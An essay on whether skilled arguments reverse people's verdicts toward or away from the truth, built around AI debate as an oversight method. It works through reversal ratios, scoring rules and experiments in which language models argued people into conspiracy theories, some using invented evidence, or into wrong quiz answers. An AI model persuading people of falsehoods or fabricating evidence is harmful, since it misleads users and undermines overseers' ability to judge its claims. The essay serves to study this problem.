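# Whether skilled rhetoric can reverse human verdicts in either direction

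## What it means for an argument to reverse a verdict

An argument reverses a verdict when it leads a person who had settled on one answer to settle on the opposite one. This matters most when the person cannot check the answer directly, as with jurors and people who supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal from AI safety treats an argument as misleading if a capable opponent could talk the listener out of its conclusion. The proposal works only if true conclusions are harder to overturn than false ones, and people have disagreed about that since the fifth century BC.

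A juror in a burglary trial might decide to convict after the prosecutor's closing speech emphasises that a neighbour saw the defendant's van outside the house. The defence lawyer then explains that the defendant delivers parcels on that street every day, and the juror would now acquit. In reply, the prosecutor reads out the delivery firm's log, which lists no parcels for that street on the day of the burglary, and the juror again favours conviction.

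The juror is the *judge*, meaning the person or AI model that must decide but cannot check the answer directly. A *verdict* is the answer the judge has settled on after hearing everything so far, so this juror has had three. A *critic* is anyone who replies to an earlier argument in order to change the verdict. The defence lawyer was one, and the prosecutor became one by replying. A *reversal* is a change from one answer to the other, and there were two. The juror still does not know whether the defendant did it, and a fourth speech about sloppy record-keeping at the delivery firm might produce a third reversal.

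### Reversals, confidence and the four outcomes

An argument reverses a verdict when it makes a judge switch sides, however much or little the judge's confidence changes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded verdicts and confidence separately when they had AI models argue about little-known scientific and technological developments in front of human and AI judges. Each judge picked one of two statements and rated their confidence in the pick from 0 to 100, then did both again after the arguments. On a scale like that, a juror whose confidence in a conviction drops from 90 to 20 has not reversed, because they would still vote to convict. A juror who switches from conviction to acquittal has reversed, even if their confidence was only 10 both times and their view changed much less than the first juror's.

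A count of reversals partly measures how many judges were unsure to begin with. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more among human judges who were less confident at the start, though in a sample of that size the difference could easily be due to chance.

Reversals also have a direction, which only someone who knows the right answer can see. Experimenters usually do know it, even though their judges do not, and can sort every case by its first verdict and its final one:

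| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First verdict right** | Right verdict kept | Reversal away from the truth |
| **First verdict wrong** | Reversal toward the truth | Wrong verdict kept |

Comparing only how often judges were right at the start and at the end, without the table, can mislead badly. Suppose 30 of 100 jurors start with the right verdict, and a speech then reverses half of all verdicts regardless of which are right. Fifteen right verdicts become wrong and 35 wrong ones become right, so accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. It rises because there were more wrong verdicts to reverse, even though the speech had no tendency to favour the truth.

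The *reversal ratio* corrects for this. It is the share of wrong verdicts that get reversed divided by the share of right verdicts that get reversed. In the example both shares are one half, so the ratio is 1, and a ratio of 1 means that reversal carries no information about truth. Write *p* for the share of first verdicts that are right, *w* for the share of wrong verdicts reversed and *r* for the share of right verdicts reversed. Then

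final accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*,

and accuracy rises exactly when *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The better the judges are at the start, the higher the ratio has to be before argument does them any good. With 80 of 100 jurors right at first, a speech that reverses 40% of the wrong verdicts and only 20% of the right ones has a ratio of 2, clearly on the side of truth, and it still drags accuracy down from 80% to 72%.

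When Carro and colleagues used the model Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge without giving it a prior belief, its accuracy went from about 85% before the debates to 79% after. With about 85% of first verdicts right, wrong verdicts would have had to flip at nearly six times the rate of right ones to keep accuracy level. The drop, which was not statistically significant, is therefore compatible with debates that flipped wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones. Much of their study avoids this problem by design, because about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. When half of the first verdicts are right, accuracy rises or falls depending on whether wrong or right verdicts flip more often.

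### Where the reversal test comes from

Computer vision offers a model for detecting a bad argument by what happens to the verdict. An image classifier assigns pictures to categories, and an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the classifier err. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give the standard example of a panda photograph that a classifier labels a gibbon after a change too small to see. They judge whether an altered picture has fooled the classifier by comparing its output with the label people gave the original picture, assuming that a small alteration doesn't change the correct label.

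"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" defines an adversarial example by the mistake it causes. If the definition were disagreement with human judgement, an adversarial example for humans would be impossible, since humans cannot disagree with themselves. Yet when 38 people saw pictures for roughly a fifteenth of a second, alterations built to fool machines also influenced what the people thought they saw.

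A misleading argument resembles an adversarial input, but the comparison requires a correct label, such as we have for a picture of a panda. There may be nobody who can supply one when the question is whether an unfamiliar proof is valid or whether an AI system's plan is safe. The judge's own opinion cannot serve as the label, because that opinion is what the attack targets.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a critic as the substitute. It describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements to a human, who then decides which of them wins. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers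 that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

The human could have felt sure at any of these points, so Irving and colleagues end the exchange when the losing side resigns, not when the human feels certain. A side resigns when it no longer expects another statement to change the human's mind.

The *reversal test* turns this stopping rule into a definition by calling an argument misleading if some competent critic could reverse the verdict it produced. The test requires no label. The critic must be competent because surviving a weak critic shows little about an argument. *AI safety via debate* warns that if one debater is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. The critic doesn't have to actually reply, as long as a reply exists that would reverse the verdict.

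The stopping rule has different consequences when it is used as a definition, however. *AI safety via debate* treats a verdict that still swings with every new statement at the end of a debate as a sign that the method is not working. Under the reversal test, the same swings would make each argument in turn count as misleading, and a critic skilled enough to overturn any verdict would make even sound arguments count as misleading.

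### An old dispute about orators

The Greeks argued over whether such a critic could exist. Protagoras of Abdera, who lived from about 490 to 420 BC according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists*, taught argument for high fees. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), says Protagoras was the first to hold that every question has two opposing sides. He also reports that Protagoras founded debating contests, and cites an earlier writer who said Protagoras was the first to show how to attack and refute any proposition.

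The *Dissoi Logoi* (1979 translation), or "double arguments", is a surviving handbook that gives some idea of the exercise. Most scholars place the anonymous treatise around 400 BC, according to the Cambridge *Dissoi Logoi* (2012). The treatise argues that good and bad are the same thing (illness is bad for the sick and good for doctors), then that they are different, and treats justice and truth in the same way. Its chapter on truth uses the trial of a man accused of robbing a temple. The same words of accusation are true if the robbery happened and false if it did not, and the treatise notes that the jurors were not there.

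The claim that opposed arguments exist on every question is fairly weak, however, because one of the two could be feeble. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of oratory, makes a stronger claim in Plato's *Gorgias*. He says he has often persuaded patients to take medicine or submit to surgery after their own doctor had failed, and that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for the post of city physician. These boasts belong in different cells of the table, though Gorgias credits the same skill with both. The patient who finally takes the medicine has presumably moved toward the truth, while an assembly that would otherwise have hired the doctor has moved away from it. Socrates then gets Gorgias to concede that the orator beats the doctor only in front of people who know nothing about medicine. This concession is smaller than it looks, since a judge who cannot check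 the answer is in the same position.

The most famous demonstration took place in Rome, in 155 BC according to Hahm (2009), *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus (Cicero, Rep. 3.8–31)*. Carneades, a philosopher of Plato's Academy whom the Athenians had sent as an ambassador, spoke at length in praise of justice before an audience that included Cato. The next day he refuted his own case. The Christian writer Lactantius, in *The Divine Institutes*, says that Carneades had gathered the arguments for justice so that he could overthrow them.

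The episode is weak evidence of reversal. Lactantius wrote more than four centuries later and does not report what the listeners believed on either evening. He also thought justice had been an easy target because its pagan defenders did not understand it. If he was right, Carneades' attack exposed a weak defence and shows little about the power of rhetoric. Cicero restaged the contest as a dialogue in *On the Republic* (1928 translation) but swapped the order, so that Philus first repeats Carneades' attack on justice and Laelius then defends it. Laelius says that Philus likes to argue the other side because he considers it the easiest way to reach the truth.

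In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle accepts that an orator must be able to argue both sides of a question, to see the facts clearly and to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. But he denies that the facts support both sides equally. What is true and what is better is, he says, "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He knows that judges can go wrong. He compares stirring a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he grants that even the most exact knowledge will not persuade some audiences. But when a court reaches a bad decision, he blames the speakers on the side of truth for arguing badly.

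That last move makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever the true side loses, the loss can be blamed on poor advocacy. The claim that truth wins between *competent* arguers has the same problem unless competence is measured by something other than winning.

### The claim that lying is harder

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on a claim similar to Aristotle's, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The intuition is that a lie needs more lies to support it. In one of their informal games, two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, Bob says it shows a dog, and Alice points to a small rectangle that contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to call it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom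 of the rectangle. They continue until Bob runs out of plausible stories and Alice uses her one chance to reveal a single pixel.

This wording compares a liar's task with that of an honest critic who answers the liar, which is the bottom row of the table, where the first verdict is wrong. The reversal test also needs the top row, where a dishonest critic who attacks a true argument must usually fail. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) covers both rows by restating the hypothesis as the claim that lies are easier to refute than the truth when the debaters play optimally. The dishonest critic is also telling a lie, which the honest side could refute in a debate with turns left, but the reversal test as it stands ends with the critic.

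The claim may also hold for some questions and fail for others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that misleading arguments let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer on a question such as which of two immigration policies is more beneficial. Carro and colleagues report one pattern among AI judges that could count against the claim.

Researchers mostly study whether arguments reverse verdicts in two formats. In a *debate*, two arguers defend opposite answers before a judge. In the original version, both AI systems could choose the same answer and neither had to lie, but experiments generally assign the sides so that one arguer always defends the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues, for example, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement and another defend a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In a *consultancy*,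 a single arguer tries to persuade the judge of an assigned side, without an opponent. Carro and colleagues, who take this format from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge question the consultant, and those questions are the only challenge to a consultant defending the false statement.

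## Why a simple reversal test can flag every argument

If a good enough critic can always change the judge's mind, the reversal test flags every argument as misleading, including the true ones and the critic's own.

Let a *history* *h* be everything the arguers have said so far, in order, and let *V*(*h*) be the judge's verdict after hearing it. Let *C* be the set of replies that critics may make. An argument *x* is misleading if *C* contains a reply *c* for which

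*V*(*x*, *c*) ≠ *V*(*x*).

Suppose that every verdict is reversible, meaning that for every history *h* some reply *c* in *C* gives *V*(*h*, *c*) ≠ *V*(*h*). Hearing any argument *x* alone is a history, so some reply *c* reverses the verdict and the test flags *x*, whether or not *x* is true. Some further reply *c*′ reverses the new verdict, *V*(*x*, *c*), so the test flags *c* too. The same applies to *c*′ and every reply after it.

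### A judge who sides with the last speaker

The simplest judge whose verdicts can be reversed in either direction believes whoever spoke last. Suppose this judge considers three claims. For each, an arguer speaks in favor, a critic replies, and someone could still answer the critic.

| Claim | Opening argument | Critic's reply | What the test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is hotter than Mercury (true) | Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat | Mercury is closer to the Sun | Both |
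| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | The Australian parliament sits there | Sydney is a far bigger city | Both |
| 91 is a prime number (false) | 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it | 7 × 13 = 91 | Both |

The critic leads the judge away from the truth on the first two claims and toward it on the third, but the test gives the same result for all three replies. All six statements in the middle columns are true. Mercury is closer to the Sun, and the judge's only mistake is concluding that it must be hotter.

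Few real judges are this gullible, but a careful reasoner can behave the same way. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey describe a judge who follows the rules of probability correctly and still changes sides after every new fact. In a small version of their example, the judge must decide whether five closed boxes contain an odd or even number of coins. The judge thinks each box has a 1% chance of holding a coin, and so starts about 95% confident that the number is even, most likely zero. In fact, every box holds a coin. One arguer opens a box, and the judge becomes 96% confident that the number is odd. The opponent opens another, and the judge becomes 97% confident that it is even. The third box makes the judge 98% confident that it is odd, the fourth makes the judge 99% confident that it is even, and the fifth proves that it is odd.

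Both arguers showed the judge only facts, and the judge grew more confident with every reversal. A critic who may open one box can reverse each of the first four verdicts, so the test flags the first four openings, even though two of them moved the judge to the right answer. The example depends on bad luck, because five coins will turn up only about once in ten billion cases if the judge's beliefs about the boxes are accurate. Kovařík and Carey add that such behaviour might become the norm if the judge's beliefs are biased.

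### The choice of critics decides the result

Adding replies to *C* never reduces the number of arguments the test flags. The test flags nothing if *C* is empty and may well flag everything if *C* contains every possible string of words. The result therefore depends heavily on who may act as a critic and under what rules.

Irving and colleagues suggest matching the two sides' skill by having one AI system play both. This stops one arguer from outclassing the other, but both can still be skilled enough to talk a particular judge into anything.

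Limiting the length of statements might make manipulation harder. Irving and colleagues think an AI system is unlikely to manipulate a person into something dangerous with a single short sentence, so they favour short statements, which give the other side a chance to point out the manipulation. But short limits can also hurt the honest side. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the true answer is "yes" only if every condition on a list holds. The honest arguer has to establish all of them, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

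The test's result also depends on whether anyone may answer the critic. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on an AI safety forum, Demski (2020) imagines a person who has found $100 and asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office. The first answers that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second then concedes. If the exchange stops at the objection, the reversal test flags the advice to buy a kitten, even though that advice wins once the first system replies.

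Something similar holds for groups. In Chung and Duggan's formal theory of democratic deliberation, short-sighted discussion leaves the long-run outcome indeterminate, while debate converges.

### Honest and dishonest critics

If a dishonest critic is skilled enough, the test flags every argument, as the proof shows. Perhaps the definition should instead count an argument as misleading if an *honest* critic could reverse the verdict, but it is hard to say what makes a critic honest.

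It could mean that the critic says only true things. The critics in the table and the people opening boxes did that, and the test still flagged sound arguments.

The reversal test works well if critics may argue only for the right answer, because they then never try to reverse a right verdict. But to enforce that rule, somebody has to know which answer is right, and that person could check the verdict directly instead of using the test. Choosing critics this way therefore requires the same truth standard that the test was supposed to replace.

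A third option is to let a critic say only what it believes. This one isn't circular, because a person can establish what a critic believes without knowing whether the belief is true. But it requires some way of looking inside the critic, and sincere critics can be wrong. Demski considers a "magical transparency technology" that would reveal when an AI system is reasoning about how to convince people instead of about the question, and treats it as an optional extra to the proposal.

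Demski describes the dilemma using *defeaters*, explanations that defeat a proposal or argument. An AI system trained to produce them could learn to argue a person out of almost anything, and there is no ground truth for telling real defeaters from fake ones. Irving and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they consider rewarding both debaters for honesty. Without a prior definition of honesty, they say, the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

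Demski's solution is to assume that every fake defeater has a defeater of its own, so that somebody can always expose a bad objection. In the comments under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this is not enough, because if good arguments always have defeaters too, nothing in the structure of the exchange separates honest arguers from dishonest ones. Shah thought that at least some honest arguments must be impossible to defeat. Demski was reluctant to assume even that, and preferred to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing reply to any claim, but that dishonest replies might be much harder to find than honest ones.

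### Unequal reversal rates are enough

Under Demski's weaker assumption, a modified version of the test can still be useful. The original definition depends on whether a reversing reply exists. We can instead measure how often a given critic finds one, and whether it does so more often when the verdict is wrong.

The reversal ratio *R* = *w*/*r* measures this difference, with *w* and *r* again the shares of wrong and right verdicts that the critic reverses. If a share *p* of first verdicts are right, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a verdict was right, once the critic has reversed it, are

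*pr* / ((1 − *p*)*w*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) ÷ *R*.

A reversal divides the odds that the first verdict was right by the reversal ratio, which is the reversal rate for wrong verdicts divided by the rate for right ones. A reversal is therefore evidence against the first verdict if wrong verdicts are reversed more often than right ones, even when right verdicts are often reversed too.

If 800 of 1,000 verdicts are right, confidence in any one of them starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In this example, the critic reverses 60% of the wrong verdicts, or 120 of the 200. For ratios of 1, 3 and 10, the table shows how confidence in the first verdict should change when the critic reverses it and when the critic tries and fails.

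| Reversal ratio | Right verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts reversed | Confidence in first verdict after a reversal | Confidence if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 160 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 48 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 29% | 90% |

At a ratio of 1, a reversal gives the judge no evidence about which verdict is right. At a ratio of 3, it is real evidence against the first verdict, but that verdict is still more likely to be right than wrong, even though the judge found the critic convincing. The new verdict becomes the better bet only when the ratio is above 4, which is the odds the judge started with. A yes-or-no reversal test ignores the ratio. At a ratio of 3, it flags 280 arguments, 160 of which had led the judge to the right answer.

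The last column depends on more than the ratio. A weak critic who reverses 3% of wrong verdicts and 1% of right ones also has a ratio of 3, but a verdict that survives this critic warrants 80.3% confidence, barely more than before. The requirement that the critic be competent therefore means, more exactly, that the critic must reverse a large share of the wrong verdicts for survival to raise confidence much.

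None of this helps a judge who doesn't know the ratio. Researchers can estimate it on questions whose answers they know, as Carro and colleagues did when they counted belief reversals in both directions. Applying the estimate to a question nobody can check assumes that the critic does about as well there. I expect that assumption to be least reliable for unfamiliar questions and for critics more capable than the ones in the experiment.

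An average can also hide the cases that matter. Demski notes that some lies are easier to make convincing than others, and a dishonest arguer who can choose will pick an easy one. A critic might average a ratio of 10 across a broad set of questions but have a ratio below 1 on the few where a falsehood sounds better than the truth.

### Changing the judge's rules

The judge's habits determine both *w* and *r*, so people hopeful about debate have looked for better ways of judging. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish misleading behaviour whenever the other side exposes it, and to count one exposed flaw against an arguer even if the arguer's other points were convincing. They also cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions told them to answer from what is known rather than what they personally believe.

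Under these instructions, the judge must still decide whether an exposed flaw is real. A judge told to accept every unanswered objection would not have to decide this, but would side with whoever spoke last, like the judge in the first table.

Demski illustrates the problem with a person who checks delivery routes proposed by an AI system and approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without looking at the distances. Demski admits that the example is a little absurd, and assumes that people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough. Shah suggests that a judge like this follow a rule of never accepting an argument before asking for the best defeater to it. The rule helps if exchanges end quickly, because the honest side then reaches a point that no dishonest reply can defeat. Shah agrees that if exchanges can go on forever, honesty is only one of several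 strategies that might win.

Another option is to change how the arguers are scored. Under Demski's rule, an arguer gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and loses 2 points if the next reply seems to defeat theirs. If the chance of that loss is *s*, a convincing reply earns 1 − 2*s* points on average, so an arguer benefits from speaking only when *s* is below one half. The rule therefore encourages true replies and discourages false ones if opponents defeat false replies more than half the time and true replies less than half the time. Shah pointed out that if a dishonest arguer can usually defeat a true objection, the honest side does best to stay silent, which leaves the first speaker's lie unchallenged. Demski later conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer this scoring to the ordinary kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

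Heckett and Conitzer (2025) give a more encouraging mathematical result in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks that every example supports the side that submitted it. Both economists are sure to have four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that each can make a case. In the same way, a judge learns nothing from the existence of a reversing reply when every verdict has one.

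The politician can still find out which side has more examples to choose from by making an arbitrary demand. For instance, the politician could favour examples from countries with seven-letter names, which the economist with more examples is more likely to have. More generally, the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible submissions and pick whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Suppose 32 examples support one side and 8 support the other. If each economist submits one example, the economist with fewer examples wrongly wins 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time. If each submits a set of four, that economist has 70 sets to choose from while the other has 35,960, so the wrong economist wins only about 0.2% of the time.

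Heckett and Conitzer prove that when neither side knows which arguments the other has, the error under such rules shrinks roughly in proportion as the advantage in available arguments grows. When both sides know, suitable rules can make it shrink much faster. These rules are hard to apply in practice, because with 200 historical periods to draw on, the politician would have to rank about 65 million sets of four. The politician must also be able to check each example. Otherwise the economist with 8 examples could invent whichever ones the ranking favoured, and the number of real examples each side had would no longer matter.

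## How far one unopposed arguer can move people in each direction

The easiest way to estimate a reversal ratio is to use a consultancy, in which one arguer has no opponent. Researchers can then compare how far people move when the arguer's assigned side is right with how far they move when it is wrong.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions in three preregistered experiments, fixing the design and most of the main analyses in advance. Each of 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers used an AI classifier to check that people were unsure, and kept only those whose rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o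 to argue for or against each person's theory. Each person then discussed the theory with the model, sending up to ten messages, and rated their confidence again.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to comply with harmful requests. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o with another 814 people. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9.

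One participant in Study 1 started 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. The model described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, and the participant finished 99% confident.

Some conspiracy theories are true, and Costello and colleagues use them only as a stand-in for claims with little credible support. If believing a theory counts as the wrong verdict, GPT-4o moved people away from the truth about as far as it moved them toward it. People's impressions of the arguments didn't help them identify the right verdict either. In Study 1, they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and they found the model more collaborative when it argued for a theory. That may be because they had picked theories they already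 half believed, so a model arguing against a theory had to challenge their judgement.

The effects behind these averages varied by topic. Among 43 people who discussed the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, arguments against it lowered belief by 26 points and arguments for it raised belief by 19. Among 56 who discussed the manipulation of US elections, arguments for the theory raised belief by 14 points, while arguments against it lowered belief by only 6, a drop that could have been due to chance. The groups are small, but the results are consistent with the worry that a critic with a respectable average can still do badly on particular questions.

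The averages also don't show how differently people moved in the two directions. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of the people the model argued out of a theory, but in only 8% of those it argued into one. Smaller shifts were more common among the people it argued into a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded fewer people, but more thoroughly, to give one up. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because people who start at around 55 have more room to fall than to rise.

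### When a shift becomes a reversal

A 12-point fall from 55 to 43 reverses a person's verdict, but someone who falls from 90 to 78 still believes the theory.

An equally strong argument might move the second person by less than 12 points. Going from 55 to 43 multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 0.62. If the argument is evidence of a fixed strength, it should also multiply the second person's odds by 0.62, which moves that person only from 90 to about 85. An argument has to divide the odds by more than 9 to reverse the second person's verdict, but only by a little over 1.2 to reverse the verdict of the person at 55.

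Costello and colleagues recruited unsure people, whose verdicts were therefore unusually easy to reverse. Suppose that first ratings were spread evenly between 25 and 75, and that every conversation moved belief by the average amount. Arguments against a theory in Study 1 would then reverse everyone who started between 50 and 62.1, or 48% of those who leaned toward believing. Arguments for a theory would reverse everyone who started between 36.3 and 50, or 55% of those who leaned against. If first ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same shifts would reverse only 24% and 27%. In this example, recruiting unsure people doubles both rates but leaves the ratio of the first to the second at about 0.9.

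Under the same assumptions, the reversal ratio is the average fall divided by the average rise, so it can be estimated roughly for all three studies. In Study 3, described below, the model had to stick to accurate claims.

| | Average rise when arguing for a theory | Average fall when arguing against it | Implied reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
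| Study 2: standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Study 3: accurate claims only | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Real conversations move some people more than others, and this matters most for confident people. An argument that lowers everyone's belief by 12 points reverses the verdict of everyone who starts at 55 and no one who starts at 90. An argument that lowers belief by 50 points in 24% of people and doesn't affect the rest would have the same average effect, but it would reverse the verdicts of 24% of people at either starting point.

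So the large shifts in Study 1 may be a better guide to confident verdicts than the averages are. Someone at 90 or 10 has to move more than 40 points to change sides. If confident people reacted as the unsure participants did, about 16% of confident believers and 8% of confident disbelievers would reverse or come close. They may well react differently, since a person at 90 often has reasons or loyalties that an unsure person lacks. The finding that truth had no advantage applies to people who were already close to the middle.

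### Corrections and accurate claims

After the model had argued people into a theory, they read a notice that the model might have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to confirm they understood it. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut every false claim in detail. Their belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 points in Study 2, ending slightly lower than before the first conversation.

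This shows that false beliefs a few minutes old are easy to undo, at least for a critic with such advantages. An ordinary critic cannot count on an official notice that the previous speaker was deceiving people. The notice may account for some of the 17.7 points, but the experiment cannot show how many.

No one tested the reverse, in which people whom the model had argued *out* of a theory would read a notice that they had been deceived, or talk to a second AI that defended the theory. A false correction might have undone the true arguments just as thoroughly.

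Study 3 tested a simpler remedy on 818 people. Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but arguments for them raised it by only 4.8.

About half of this gap arose because the model sometimes failed to argue its side. In roughly 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. The model often began by supporting the theory, then abandoned that position as it brought up accurate facts. Without these conversations, the average rise would have been around 8 points. Among theories that the model would argue both for and against, arguing for a theory still moved people 3.2 points less than arguing against it.

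Instructing critics to say only true things therefore gave the truth some advantage here, but only because GPT-4o could tell many of the false claims from the true ones. On a question the model gets wrong, the same instruction might help the wrong side.

Accurate claims also misled some people. In the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theories still raised belief by 8.2 points. A speaker can leave out context, or put two true facts side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion.

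### A quiz with right answers

Quiz questions let researchers count right and wrong answers directly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions each on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during it with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's input might not be helpful.

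People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

Human persuaders moved accuracy equally in both directions, but they changed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, because there were fewer wrong answers. Of every 1,000 answers that people gave alone, 702 were right and 298 were wrong. The persuaders corrected 78 of the wrong answers, or 26%, when they raised accuracy by 7.8 points. They overturned 78 of the right answers, or 11%, when they lowered it by the same amount. The reversal ratio, the first share divided by the second, is 2.4. The table shows the same calculation for Claude and for a follow-up study with the model DeepSeek v3, which used partly different questions.

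| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 70.2% | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 41% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 34% | 23% | 1.4 |

These figures estimate net change by comparing quiz takers who had a persuader with a separate group who worked alone, because those with a persuader did not first commit to an answer on their own. The margins of error are too wide to rank the three persuaders by ratio, but the share of wrong answers corrected was larger than the share of right answers overturned for all three.

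Arguments for the truth fared better here than in the first two conspiracy studies, perhaps because many quiz takers knew the answer or could work it out. People readily accept a correction when they are guessing but are hard to talk out of a capital city they remember. A judge who cannot check the answer at all lacks this protection against false arguments.

Even with a ratio of about 2, the arguers did not help on balance. In this quiz, Claude's greater skill at persuasion helped people when it argued for the right answer but hurt them slightly more when it argued for the wrong one. Someone who met Claude on each side half the time would get about 68.8% of the questions right, slightly fewer than someone working alone. By the earlier formula, people who start out 70% right need a ratio above about 2.4 to benefit.

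Quiz takers became warier of Claude's arguments for wrong answers over the ten questions. They followed those arguments less often by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but showed no clear decline in following its arguments for right answers. When someone stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, they followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. This defence depends on knowing some of the answers. A judge could use it by mixing questions with known answers into a series of harder ones, although a clever arguer might support the right answer on any question it recognised as a check.

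### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Most political opinions have no agreed right answer, so studies of political persuasion cannot sort reversals by direction. They can still check whether the persuader's factual claims are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims using an AI system with web search, which they compared with professional fact-checkers.

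The models persuaded people most when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than a version from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling the March version to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive still, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

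Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, false claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The results suggest that the models became less accurate as a side effect of making more claims.

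This is still bad for the truth if listeners count claims without discounting false ones, because invented evidence can make up for a shortage of real evidence, as it could for Heckett and Conitzer's economists.

Later experiments indicate that listeners discount false claims very little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy proposals. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

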